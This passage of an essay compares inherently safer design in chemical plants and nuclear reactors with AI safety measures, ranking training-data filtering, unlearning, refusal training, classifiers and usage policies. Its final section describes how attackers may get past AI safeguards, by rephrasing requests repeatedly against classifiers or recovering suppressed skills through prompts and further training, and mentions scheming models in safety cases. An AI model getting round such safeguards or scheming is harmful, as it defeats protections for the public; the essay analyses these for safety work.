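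The plant's owners adopted the more dangerous intermediate partly to get rid of other problems. The old process was highly corrosive, generated a lot of waste, and converted only 86% of the naphthol into carbaryl, against 92% for the new one. Keeping the old process would not have removed every deadly substance, because it still needed phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

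### The alternatives in West Virginia

The Institute plant kept storing MIC for decades after Bhopal, and the German company Bayer eventually came to own it. In August 2008 an explosion there killed two workers. The National Research Council set up a committee mainly to judge whether Bayer could have made its pesticides in a way that put the surrounding communities at less risk.

The committee compared four options for the plant's owners: continue as before, switch to a chemical process that did not involve MIC, use MIC as soon as it was made so that none needed storing, or rearrange the equipment to store less MIC and move it shorter distances.

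Bayer had told the committee that it knew of 29 routes to MIC and had evaluated four in more detail. In 1985, when Union Carbide stopped supplying MIC after Bhopal, DuPont had developed the route that was most attractive for the neighbours. DuPont's process makes MIC as a gas and feeds it almost immediately into pesticide production, so its plant at La Porte, Texas, stored none. But by Bayer's analysis, the MIC was less pure than Union Carbide's (99.9%). This mattered for aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide that Bayer's contractors and customers handled as coated granules, because impurities could make the granules clump in farmers' equipment.

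The other routes also had drawbacks. A cyanate-based route required some storage and produced about 1.5 kilograms of solid waste per kilogram of MIC, which would be about 27,000 tonnes a year at an output of 40 million pounds of MIC. From 1971 to 2002, Bayer used a route at Dormagen in Germany that did not need phosgene or chlorine as inputs but generated large amounts of phenol. The Italian company Enichem had a related process with the same by-product. Rhône-Poulenc, a previous owner of the Institute plant, studied Enichem's process closely in the late 1980s.

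No route was best on every criterion. All four produced MIC as a gas, while the plant's later stages were built for a liquid, and nobody had run any of them on the scale of the existing process. The committee could not be sure that its comparison was complete, because the records Bayer provided were disjointed and ranged from detailed analyses to undated handwritten notes. Those records are sparse for a decision about one of the most notorious chemicals in the industry, and they make it hard to know how seriously the plant's successive owners had considered alternatives.

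Bayer announced during the study that it would not resume making MIC. This removed the hazard from the site, but Bayer's reasons were mainly commercial and regulatory. The pesticides' registrations were ending, and the economics of the remaining products had changed. The committee noted that giving up such pesticides, or pesticides in general, could still harm society through lost crops, higher food prices and possibly hunger in poor countries.

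The committee's most useful contribution is its rule that engineers can call a process "inherently safer" only with respect to a specified hazard or group of hazards. One process can be inherently safer than another with respect to the acute toxicity of one raw material, for example, but that comparison does not cover fire, explosion or long-term poisoning.

The La Porte plant illustrates the rule. It had no tank of methyl isocyanate, so it was inherently safer than the Institute plant in that respect. But in November 2014, four workers died there in a leak of methyl mercaptan, another toxic chemical that DuPont used to make insecticides.

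The Center for Chemical Process Safety set a similar condition in 2010, when the US Department of Homeland Security asked it for a scientific definition of inherently safer technology. Under its definition, a technology can be inherently safer only in comparison with a different technology, and anyone making the comparison has to describe the hazard, its location and the people it could affect.

### When removing one hazard creates another

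The usual objection to inherently safer design is that a company may create a new hazard when it removes an old one, or just move the old one somewhere else. People who work on toxic chemicals call the first problem regrettable substitution.

Refrigerants are the classic case of a safer substitute that created a different hazard. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which were toxic, flammable or both, and leaks killed people in their homes. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are barely toxic, making refrigerators inherently safer for the households that used them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use. Many of their replacements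 spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Many household refrigerators now contain isobutane, which is flammable, so the industry has partly returned to the type of hazard it set out to avoid. However, a modern refrigerator needs only some tens of grams, and minimising the quantity has made tolerable a substance that substitution was supposed to replace.

Reducing a hazard at a plant can move some of it elsewhere, and this is easy to miss. Suppose a plant uses 360 tonnes of chlorine a year, delivered by rail in four loads of 90 tonnes and stored in a large tank. To reduce the worst possible leak, the plant replaces the tank with one that holds 18 tonnes, a single lorry load. The worst possible leak at the plant falls by four fifths. But the plant now needs 20 deliveries a year, so workers connect and disconnect hoses five times as often, and lorries carry chlorine through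 towns that were not exposed to it before. Whether people as a whole are safer depends on the chance of an accident per trip and on who lives beside the road. The plant's own safety report might record only the smaller worst-case leak.

Defenders of inherently safer design accept all this, but reply that a fair comparison covers every hazard over the whole life of the process. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's 2010 definition requires people choosing a technology to consider its entire life cycle, all the hazards and risks, and the possible transfer of risk from one group of people to another. The process safety engineer Dennis Hendershot, whose work the National Research Council draws on, follows a technology from early research through design, construction and start-up to operation and later modification. On this view, the mistake at the chlorine plant was to count only the hazards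 inside its fence.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes Kletz's slogan harder to apply. The slogan was attractive because anyone could use it without estimating probabilities. Once the comparison has to include lorry accidents, waste and greenhouse warming, engineers need estimates for all of them and lose much of the certainty. The narrower claim about the specified hazard still holds, because the site has 18 tonnes of chlorine and cannot leak 90.

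A life-cycle comparison also cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Even the most careful engineer in 1930 would have approved of CFCs, because the research showing that they damage the ozone layer was more than forty years away. The National Research Council concludes that a plant always needs a suitable mixture of inherent, passive, active and procedural measures, and that managers who install one inherently safer process must not become lax about the other measures.

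### What American law requires

US federal rules on inherently safer design have changed several times in a decade, which may be a sign that it is not plainly better. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California were early to require hazardous plants to consider inherently safer processes. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first required some companies to do so in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019, and brought back a stronger version in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024).

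The 2024 rule applies to industrial sites with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. EPA's *Fact Sheet for Regulated Facilities* sets out three duties concerning safer alternatives:

- Oil and chemical manufacturers in the programme's strictest tier must evaluate safer technologies for their processes.
- Some of them must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. These are sites within a mile of another such site, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid in a process called alkylation, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.
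- The same group must put at least one measure into practice. It can be a passive measure, an inherently safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive one.

So even at its strictest, the EPA did not require anyone to adopt an inherently safer design. It took a passive measure as the benchmark and let companies use alarms and procedures instead if these reduced the risk as much. The order of the tiers still guides where companies look first, but compliance depends on how much the measures reduce the risk, whichever tier they come from.

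The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would remove most of the requirements on safer alternatives. Existing plants would no longer have to evaluate such alternatives, assess their practicability or adopt any of them. Only newly built processes in the strictest tier would need an initial evaluation, but that requirement would extend to every industry. For existing plants the EPA would rely on inspections and enforcement, and could still demand changes from a company with a poor record.

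The EPA's main argument is about cost. It estimates that implementing the measures would cost companies about $169 million a year. Accidents at the affected sites caused an average of about $278 million a year in damage from 2014 to 2023, counting only what the EPA could express in money. The measures would therefore have to prevent roughly 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. It also argues that new technology can introduce hazards that an evaluation misses, and that several layers of ordinary protection may work as well as some inherently safer technologies, or better.

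New Jersey is the obvious place to look for better evidence. In 2019 the EPA compared accident rates and found that places with inherently safer design requirements did no better than the country as a whole. By 2022 it had decided that this comparison was nearly worthless, because New Jersey's plants in the relevant industries had between zero and two accidents a year. The 2022 judgement seems right to me, since a change of one accident a year could easily be luck.

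The same difficulty affects the accident costs in the 2026 proposal. The EPA points to 43 refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, an extremely toxic chemical for which refineries have working alternatives, although replacing it can cost as much as $900 million. Six of the 43 accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs over the decade, so the agency tentatively concludes that most refineries manage the risk well. But 43 refineries over ten years make only 430 refinery-years. If each refinery had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic release, the chance of even one release in that period would be about 4%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be likely whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Kletz's argument was mostly about accidents of this sort, and average costs over ten years provide very little information about them.

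The proposal had not taken effect by the autumn of 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reported that the EPA had extended the public comment period to 11 May (*EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal on 24 September (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*). Unless the EPA finalises it, companies must comply with the 2024 duties on safer alternatives by 10 May 2027.

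## What "inherently safe" may mean for a nuclear reactor

Chemical engineers came to accept that a process is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard. In 1991, nuclear engineers adopted a similar but stricter rule because they objected to colleagues advertising whole reactors as inherently safe. Their rule separates removing a hazard from guarding against it more sharply than the hierarchy of controls does.

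### Weinberg and the Swedish reactor

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, but the accident frightened the public and deepened a slump in orders for American reactors.

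Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, doubted that better safety equipment would be enough. A 1975 US government study had estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one melt every 50 years on average, and 5,000 would have one every four years. In 1984 Weinberg and Irving Spiewak argued in *Science* for a second nuclear era built on inherently safe reactors, which would rely more on physical laws than on pumps, valves and alert operators.

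PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety) was a reactor design from the Swedish company ASEA-Atom, later ABB Atom. It placed the reactor inside a large concrete vessel of cold water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and so stops the chain reaction. Open passages without valves joined this pool to the reactor's cooling circuit. While the pumps ran normally, balanced pressures kept the pool water out. If the pumps stopped or the core overheated, the balance would fail, and borated water would flow in, shut the reactor down and carry the heat away by natural circulation, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. The designers expected the pool to keep the core cool for about a week.

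Nobody ever built a PIUS reactor. *Report of Foreign Travel by C. W. Forsberg* (1988) describes ABB Atom's test rig, which was as tall as the planned reactor but used electrical heaters of up to 2.5 megawatts in place of nuclear fuel. The rig was built to check the computer program that simulated the reactor. Forsberg, who worked at Oak Ridge, reported an estimated cost of about $1,950 per kilowatt for a 600-megawatt PIUS plant, the same as for the company's conventional 700-megawatt plant.

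Forsberg was in Sweden for a meeting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had called to settle what such terms meant. Twenty-five people from 12 countries and the IAEA met in Västerås in late May 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster. The wording was politically urgent. Italy's parliament had decided after Chernobyl that existing reactors were unsuitable for the country, and one Italian requirement for the next reactor was that nobody should need to evacuate even if the core melted. The company whose reactor had "inherent" in its name hosted the meeting, and one of its engineers, Tor Pedersen, chaired it.

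The participants advised against the phrase "inherently safe reactor". They thought most people would take it to mean a 100% safe reactor, which seemed impossible for a reactor that produced power. They advised anyone using the phrase to add a qualification, such as "against fire" or "against core damage". Consultants to the IAEA then spent more than two years turning the draft definitions into a published document.

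### One hazard at a time

The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) sorts the hazards inside a reactor into three groups. The first is fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, together with the heat they give off. The second is excess reactivity, meaning spare capacity for the chain reaction to speed up, which can cause a surge in power. The third is the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and violent chemical reactions can release.

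A reactor would have to be free of all of these hazards to be called "inherently safe", and the consultants judged this impossible for a power reactor of any practical size. Fission products are the hardest to avoid, because the reactor makes its power by splitting atoms. They also keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat in normal operation still generates about 200 just after shutdown and around 15 a day later, which is enough to melt the core if nothing carries the heat away.

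The consultants therefore advised against calling a whole plant or its reactor "inherently safe" without qualification. They allowed the phrase for a single hazard that the designers had eliminated through their basic choices of materials and concept. In their example, a plant that contains no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, "regardless of whatever else may happen during an accident", though it may still be dangerous in every other way.

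The consultants also made the definition harder to meet than the 1988 draft from Västerås. In that draft, an inherent safety feature kept the plant safe through the laws of nature alone, provided the original configuration did not change. A reactor whose shape guaranteed its cooling would have qualified for as long as it kept that shape. Under the 1991 definition, no internal or external change, including a change in the plant's physical configuration, may make the eliminated hazard a concern again.

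Even the fire example has trouble meeting that standard. An airliner that crashed into the plant would bring fuel with it. Plants also contain more combustible material than their owners might expect. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to foam sealing a hole in a wall. The fire damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables. Someone who says that a plant contains nothing combustible has to know about the foam and the cable insulation as well as the large equipment.

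### Conclusive and probabilistic safety

If designers cannot eliminate a hazard, they have to provide engineered systems to prevent, limit or contain accidents. The IAEA consultants' main distinction was between this engineered safety and inherent safety. They called inherent safety conclusive, or deterministic, because a hazard that is absent cannot do harm, and engineered safety probabilistic, because engineered systems can in principle fail, however unlikely this is.

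On this account, removing a hazard differs in kind from guarding against it. Engineers can improve a valve until it fails once in a million demands instead of once in a thousand, but its safety is still a matter of probability. This supports putting removal at the top more clearly than the workplace accident studies do, because they did not separate removal from guarding.

But the certainty comes from the definition, as it does in NIOSH's case for elimination. The claim that a plant is "inherently safe against fire" can still be wrong, even though the property it describes is absolute.

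The safety that passive systems provide is still probabilistic. A system is passive if it needs no outside power, signal or force to work. It can rely on gravity, natural circulation or energy stored inside it, so a power cut does not disable it and nobody has to switch it on. But a passive device can break or lose its structural strength, and someone can tamper with it.

For example, Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had a cooling system that could move water without electricity but needed electricity to operate its valves. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes running through a tank of water and flowed back by gravity. In March 2011, shortly before the tsunami arrived, the operators closed a valve in this system to stop the reactor cooling too quickly. The flood then cut the power they needed to check and control the valves, and the core melted within a day.

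The IAEA consultants also distinguished passive safety from foolproofness, meaning safety against well-intentioned mistakes. A passive device may be foolproof and still be vulnerable to sabotage. This distinction matters for AI safeguards, which have to withstand people trying to defeat them.

### Four degrees of passivity

The participants at Västerås had first defined a passive component as one with no moving parts, with exceptions such as check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. Some of the experts who revised the draft disliked calling check valves passive because they thought them not reliable enough. The consultants decided that "passive" should describe how a device works and that its reliability should be judged separately, since a passive device can be badly made and an active one very dependable. They then sorted passive systems into four categories.

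| Category | What the system may involve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No moving parts and no moving fluid | The cladding that encloses the nuclear fuel |
| B | Moving fluid, driven only by conditions inside the system | Cooling by natural circulation of air or water |
| C | Moving mechanical parts | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | An outside signal to start it, with energy from a store such as a battery | Control rods that drop by gravity when automatic logic releases them |

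One example of category B is a shutdown system in which borated water enters from a pool when the pressure balance between the pool and the reactor fails. This closely matches PIUS, so the PIUS shutdown mechanism would count as passive even though the reactor has "inherent" in its name.

The consultants warned against reading the categories as a ranking. A feature in a lower category is not necessarily less desirable than one in a higher category that does the same job, because the letter shows only how far the designers have applied the passive principle. The consultants also saw an advantage in active systems, which operators can control much more precisely than passive ones. This may be especially useful during an accident.

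### The Three Mile Island test and the grace period

The consultants wanted definitions that anyone who understood a component could apply quickly. They avoided numerical thresholds because whether a design meets one depends on the analyst's assumptions and computer programs. They also required that no definition allow Three Mile Island or Chernobyl to be described as inherently safe, given what people knew before the accidents.

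The test rules out a definition such as "a reactor with less than a one in a million chance of a core melt per year", because an optimistic analyst could have estimated a risk that low for Chernobyl before 1986. The IAEA's own definition passes, because nobody could have shown that the Chernobyl reactor had no spare reactivity or no fission products. Checking definitions against systems that later failed could be useful in any field where developers make safety claims.

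"Walkaway safe" was another popular term, but the IAEA consultants thought the public might take it to mean that staff could leave after an accident. They suggested "grace period" instead, meaning the time a plant stays safe after an accident without anyone having to act. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, for example, has a design grace period of 72 hours. Calculating a plant's grace period requires a list of the accidents it covers and a limit on the radiation dose that people nearby may receive.

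A grace period stated in hours is easier to test than an absolute phrase such as "inherently safe", but it protects only against a failure to act. At Three Mile Island the operators' actions made the accident worse, and a long grace period would not by itself have prevented that.

The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in October 2023, keeps most of this. It repeats the advice against calling an entire plant or its reactor inherently safe, citing the 1991 document. It rejects "walk away safe" outright, but keeps the grace period and refers readers to the four categories of passivity.

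The 2023 guide also discourages describing a whole design as "catastrophe free" or "deterministically safe", because these terms imply absolute safety, which it calls unrealistic. It adds that describing one design this way could suggest that other designs are unsafe. An agency whose statutory role includes promoting nuclear energy has an obvious interest in avoiding that impression, but the first reason is sufficient on its own.

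The guide is looser elsewhere. It allows a passive system to be started by hand, whereas the 1991 consultants excluded manual starts even from category D. It also describes microreactors (very small reactors) as adjusting themselves in all operational conditions, a sweeping claim for a type of reactor with little operating experience. The pressure to make such claims has persisted since the 1980s. The IAEA's *Design Features to Achieve Defence in Depth in Small and Medium Sized Reactors* (2009) calls inherent and passive features a "trademark" of nearly all innovative designs in that size range.

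### Switching off the cooling on purpose

Two sets of experiments give the best evidence that some reactors can survive without active safety systems. The first took place in Idaho on 3 April 1986 at Argonne National Laboratory's Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium.

*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, by Planchon, Golden and colleagues, describes two tests that started from full power. In one, the operators stopped the flow of coolant through the core. In the other, they cut off the plant's normal route for removing heat. Neither test used a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that normally stops a reactor in an emergency. According to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the operators had deliberately taken the shutdown systems out of service.

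In both tests the reactor shut itself down, mainly because its materials expanded as they heated up. Expansion spreads the core out slightly, so more neutrons escape and the chain reaction slows. The temperature changes were mild, as Planchon and colleagues had predicted, and nothing was damaged. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* attributes the result mainly to the reactor's metal fuel. Metal conducts heat well, so the fuel was not much hotter than the coolant around it and stored little heat.

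In May 1985 the engineers stopped the coolant flow with the reactor at reduced power, so that the core would stay well below the temperature at which the fuel and its steel cladding begin to melt together. They compared the results with their calculations before trying full power.

About 60 visitors watched the 1986 tests. Chernobyl exploded 23 days later, and Till recalled in *The Integral Fast Reactor* that the contrast put EBR-II in the American news. The tests concerned a loss of cooling, whereas a surge in power destroyed Chernobyl, so INL overstates what they covered when it still says they simulated the failures behind Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Surviving an accident that starts with excess power was still a goal of EBR-II's later work.

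The second demonstration was at the Shidao Bay plant in Shandong, China. Its HTR-PM design has two reactors that share one turbine. Each reactor holds about 420,000 spherical fuel pebbles, and helium carries the heat away. Every pebble contains thousands of uranium particles coated in carbon and ceramic, which hold in the fission products up to about 1,600°C. The core is tall and narrow and produces little heat for its size, so heat can escape through the vessel wall before the fuel gets that hot.

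Engineers led by Tsinghua University tested one reactor in August 2023 and the other in September, each while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat, 80% of its design power. They switched off the power supply to see whether the heat would dissipate without active cooling. Temperatures stabilised within 36 hours, according to the trade news service NucNet. The plant began commercial operation that December.

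Similar tests had worked before, but only in reactors of up to 45 megawatts, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*. Engineers simulated a loss of coolant in one of them, the German pebble-bed reactor AVR. Size matters because a reactor's heat production grows with its volume, while the heat it can shed grows with its surface. Doubling every dimension of a core at the same power density gives eight times the heat and four times the surface. Designers who want this protection therefore have to build several small reactors.

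The Chinese team wrote that the results showed "commercial-scale inherent safety for the first time". By the IAEA's 1991 definition, that claim is too strong. The fission products and their heat were still in the reactor, and passive means removed the heat. The IAEA puts physical barriers against the release of fission products, such as the particle coatings, in category A. At roughly 12,000 per pebble, a reactor holds about five billion particles. If one in 100,000 left the factory defective, the core would contain 50,000 defective particles. The makers can get the defect rate very low, but not to zero.

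The German safety organisation GRS was similarly cautious in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. It phrased the claim of inherent safety as a question in the title and discussed the safety challenges that may remain.

### Lyman's criticism

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, made the best-known case against such claims in the 2021 report *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*. Lyman concluded that the new types of reactor it examined were unlikely to be significantly safer than existing ones, and that some could be less safe. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. In large sodium-cooled cores, boiling coolant can also speed up the chain reaction, so a small reactor like EBR-II is an uncertain guide to how large ones would behave. Lyman also objected to plans to build pebble-bed reactors without the strong,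 leak-tight containment building that surrounds most Western reactors.

The industry usually responds that sodium stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure, so a leak does not blow the coolant out of the reactor, as it can in a plant that uses water at 150 times that pressure. Both sides are right, but about different hazards. The IAEA lists both high pressure and violent chemical reactions as hazards, and sodium nearly removes the first but adds the second.

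The disagreement over containment is harder to resolve. Developers of pebble-bed reactors say that the coated particles are the containment, and that an expensive building adds little if the fuel never gets hot enough to leak. Lyman worries that it might get that hot. The 2023 tests support the developers' position for a loss of cooling in a new plant at 80% power, but they do not cover every way in which air or steam might reach hot graphite, the form of carbon that makes up most of each pebble.

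In 2008 Rainer Moormann, of the German research centre that had worked on AVR, reported that test pebbles containing wires with known melting points had reached temperatures more than 200°C above the calculated maximum in the reactor. AVR had passed its loss-of-coolant test, but its operators had been wrong about how hot its fuel was in normal use. That mistake strengthens Lyman's case for keeping a containment building, which would still work if the calculations were wrong again.

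### The British order of preference

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge the safety cases that nuclear operators have to write. These principles include an order of preference among the measures on which a safety case relies, which bears directly on whether a regulator can rank safety claims.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020) includes the principle that the underlying aim should be an inherently safe design, as far as the purpose of the facility allows. ONR defines this as a design that avoids radiological hazards instead of controlling them. Its example is a vessel in which a chain reaction cannot start, for instance because the vessel is too narrow. The vessel may still hold uranium or plutonium, so the design removes one hazard and leaves the others.

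A second principle covers whatever hazards remain. Operators should secure safety by measures as near as possible to the top of this list:

1. Passive measures that do not rely on control systems, active safety systems or people.
2. Active engineered measures that start automatically.
3. Active engineered measures that someone has to start by hand.
4. Administrative measures.
5. Measures that reduce the consequences, such as filters.

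ONR adds that using a measure near the top does not rule out lower ones that contribute to defence in depth. It also warns operators not to treat the last group as a substitute for preventing accidents.

In July 2026 ONR published a draft of a shorter, revised edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). ONR (2026) took comments until 18 September and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. The draft drops consequence-reducing measures from the list and keeps the other four in the same order. It explains that ONR uses this order because it generally expects passive measures to be more reliable than active ones, and automatic measures to be more reliable than manual or administrative ones. This is compatible with the IAEA consultants' refusal to make reliability part of the meaning of "passive", because ONR says only that it "generally"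 expects passive measures to be more reliable.

ONR applies the order flexibly. The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the draft tells inspectors to seek an overall balance of safety instead of enforcing each principle rigidly. The draft also sets a level of risk below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. For accidents that could kill 100 or more people, the level is 1 in 10 million per year for a whole site. An operator that credibly estimates its risk below that level will not have to replace an active system with a passive one just because passive systems rank higher.

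ONR's list therefore only partly supports premise 5, the step from ranking measures to ranking claims about them. Inspectors use the list's order when they judge a safety case, so a claim that rests on a passive system starts with an advantage over one that rests on a written procedure. But the operator must still provide evidence for either claim, and a well-supported claim about an active system can be good enough.

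Another principle in the draft is closer to the comparison between "cannot" and "can, but". Under it, the operator should show that accidents are practically eliminated if they could release a large amount of radioactivity, or release it before people nearby could be protected. The operator can do this by showing either that the sequence of events is physically impossible, or that safety measures make it extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence.

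ONR accepts either demonstration, but an operator who relies on safety measures must provide evidence that the accident sequence would be extremely rare, suitable measures at several levels of defence in depth, and both probabilistic and deterministic analysis. An operator who can prove that the accident is physically impossible does not have to meet these extra requirements. AI companies' policies similarly reduce requirements when a model is found to lack a threshold capability, but ONR does so only when the operator has shown that the accident cannot happen.

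## Where AI safety measures fall in the hierarchy

According to Premise 2, a missing capability is an eliminated hazard and a safeguard is one of the lower controls. Testing this premise requires assigning each AI safety measure to a level of the hierarchy. People have applied the categories of safety engineering to machine learning for about ten years, at first with a different kind of hazard in mind, and they still disagree about where some of the most important measures belong.

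### How the order reached AI

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes inherently safe design as a recommended first step in engineering, in which designers exclude potential hazards instead of enclosing them. For example, building with fireproof materials is better than using flammable ones and keeping them cool. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and sorts them into inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as extra strength), safe fail (a system that stays safe when it breaks down) and procedural safeguards.

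*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies these four categories to AI. Its example of inherently safe design is an airship that uses no hydrogen, rather than one that uses hydrogen with equipment to stop it igniting. The machine learning systems in the paper diagnose patients, approve loans or inform prison sentences, and the hazard is that a complex model may rely on a quirk of its training data. For instance, a model might learn that scans from one hospital usually show disease, because that hospital treats the sickest patients, and then misdiagnose patients elsewhere. Inherently safe design here means using interpretable models and excluding features that do not cause the outcome, even if this makes the predictions less accurate.

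This only loosely supports premise 2. Varshney wanted to exclude sources of error, but a model that helps someone make a toxin may be working very well. Varshney also listed the four strategies without ranking them.

Later writers have used the language of ranking more freely. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes OpenAI's combination of training and guardrails as a "hierarchy of controls" that fits a bow tie model. A bow tie diagram places preventive barriers before a feared event and barriers that limit the damage after it, so it sorts controls by when they act, not by how dependable they are. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls inability, control and alignment arguments a three-level hierarchy and cites Clymer and colleagues, who had ordered them by when developers would come to rely on them.

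### Design first in European law

The European Union has written a similar order into its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems (a category that includes software for screening job applicants) must ensure three things when they choose their measures:

- They eliminate or reduce risks through adequate design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
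- Where appropriate, they add mitigation and control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate.
- They give information to the organisations that deploy the system, and training where appropriate.

The order in Article 9 of the EU AI Act is close to that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which runs from safe design through guards to information for use. Article 9 is a precedent for putting design first in AI, but it doesn't rank a system that cannot cause a harm above one that can but is kept from doing so. It puts eliminating a risk and reducing it in the same step. That step, "design and development", also seems broad enough to include both filtering a model's training data and training the model to refuse.

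Under Article 9, the remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The first draft of the Act was stricter and would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

### An order that may not predict effectiveness

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) start from the reasoning behind Guide 51 and try to order measures for the most capable models by where they act. Measures on the training data come first, followed by measures on the model, the system around it, and the wider ecosystem, which includes governments and other companies. The researchers say data measures resemble inherently safe design because these measures act before a dangerous ability develops.

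They also doubt that a measure's place in this order shows how well it will work. Evidence so far suggests that filtering training data may leave a model robustly ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering, but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. This top-ranked measure can therefore work against one hazard and fail against another. A factory manager who stops buying a solvent does not have this problem, because the method works for every solvent.

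Ziosi and colleagues classify this as a misalignment with traditional risk management, and it weakens premise 2 considerably. If a developer cannot know in advance that a data measure will work better than a filter on the model's output, its level in the hierarchy alone is a poor reason to prefer it. But the pattern in the evidence is fairly favorable to the argument about extreme harms, since designing a biological weapon, unlike producing toxic language, is a complex scientific skill.

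### Seven measures and their levels

Ziosi and colleagues call measures that act on the model "engineering controls" but do not otherwise use the five workplace levels. The placements in the table are therefore inferred, and some are open to dispute. Each placement depends on whether the source of harm remains and whether the measure is "permanent and inseparable" from the model, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's condition for inherently safer design.

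| Measure | Nearest level | What an attacker who gets past it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Never training a capable model | Elimination | No capable model from this developer |
| Filtering training data | Elimination if the skill is absent, otherwise a smaller hazard | Whatever the model learned from the remaining data |
| Unlearning | Engineering control, or elimination if nobody can recover the skill | Possibly the whole skill |
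| Refusal training | Engineering control | The whole skill |
| Input and output classifiers | Engineering control | The whole skill, perhaps behind trained refusals |
| Account checks | Administrative control | The whole skill, behind any classifiers |
| Usage policies | Administrative control | The whole skill, behind any other measures |

A developer that never trains a capable model has eliminated the hazard from its own products. Choosing a narrower model is closer to substitution. For example, a bank could answer customers' questions with a small model that contains information about its accounts and very little about chemistry.

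Even then, the developer has to leave out the right capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises this problem with an argument about scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the argument, a model without stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) cannot cause harm by scheming, but the argument does not prove that every route to such harm requires those abilities. Safety engineers normally list the routes first. A fuller version of the safety case fixed this by going through the routes and adding controls.

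Filtering training data is harder to place. Suppose a training set has ten billion documents, 100,000 of them contain material useful for making a weapon, and a filter removes 99% of those. The model still trains on 1,000 dangerous documents, and if these contain all the important steps, it may learn them all, though probably less well than from 100,000. By contrast, a factory that removes 99% of a solvent is left with 1% of the vapour. Ziosi and colleagues list other difficulties, including cost, the many languages on the internet, and the way a text's harmfulness depends on context. Feakins and colleagues think the scale of the data makes it impossible to design out weapons knowledge completely. Filtering therefore counts as elimination only if the finished model lacks the skill.

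Unlearning is meant to remove a capability that a model already has. Ziosi and colleagues report that current techniques only suppress harmful abilities. The techniques work in most situations, but determined users can recover the abilities with prompts, further training or other attacks. Today's unlearning is therefore an engineering control. A technique that removed a capability beyond recovery would count as elimination, the top level of the hierarchy.

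Input and output classifiers are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They resemble machine guards because the user does not decide whether they run, though process engineers would class them as active controls.

Classifiers also face opponents, which machine guards usually don't. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can rephrase the request again and again. If a classifier catches 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through. Monitoring can cut these attempts short, but as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it mainly detects problems, and it reduces risk only if someone acts on the signal in time.

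Account checks resemble a workplace rule about who may climb a ladder. Software can enforce the login, but somebody still has to judge whether a customer who claims to be a microbiologist is one. Usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do, are weaker than workplace warning signs, because a worker normally wants to avoid injury, while someone planning an attack has no reason to obey the policy. The policy does give the company grounds to close the attacker's account.

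### The dispute over refusal training

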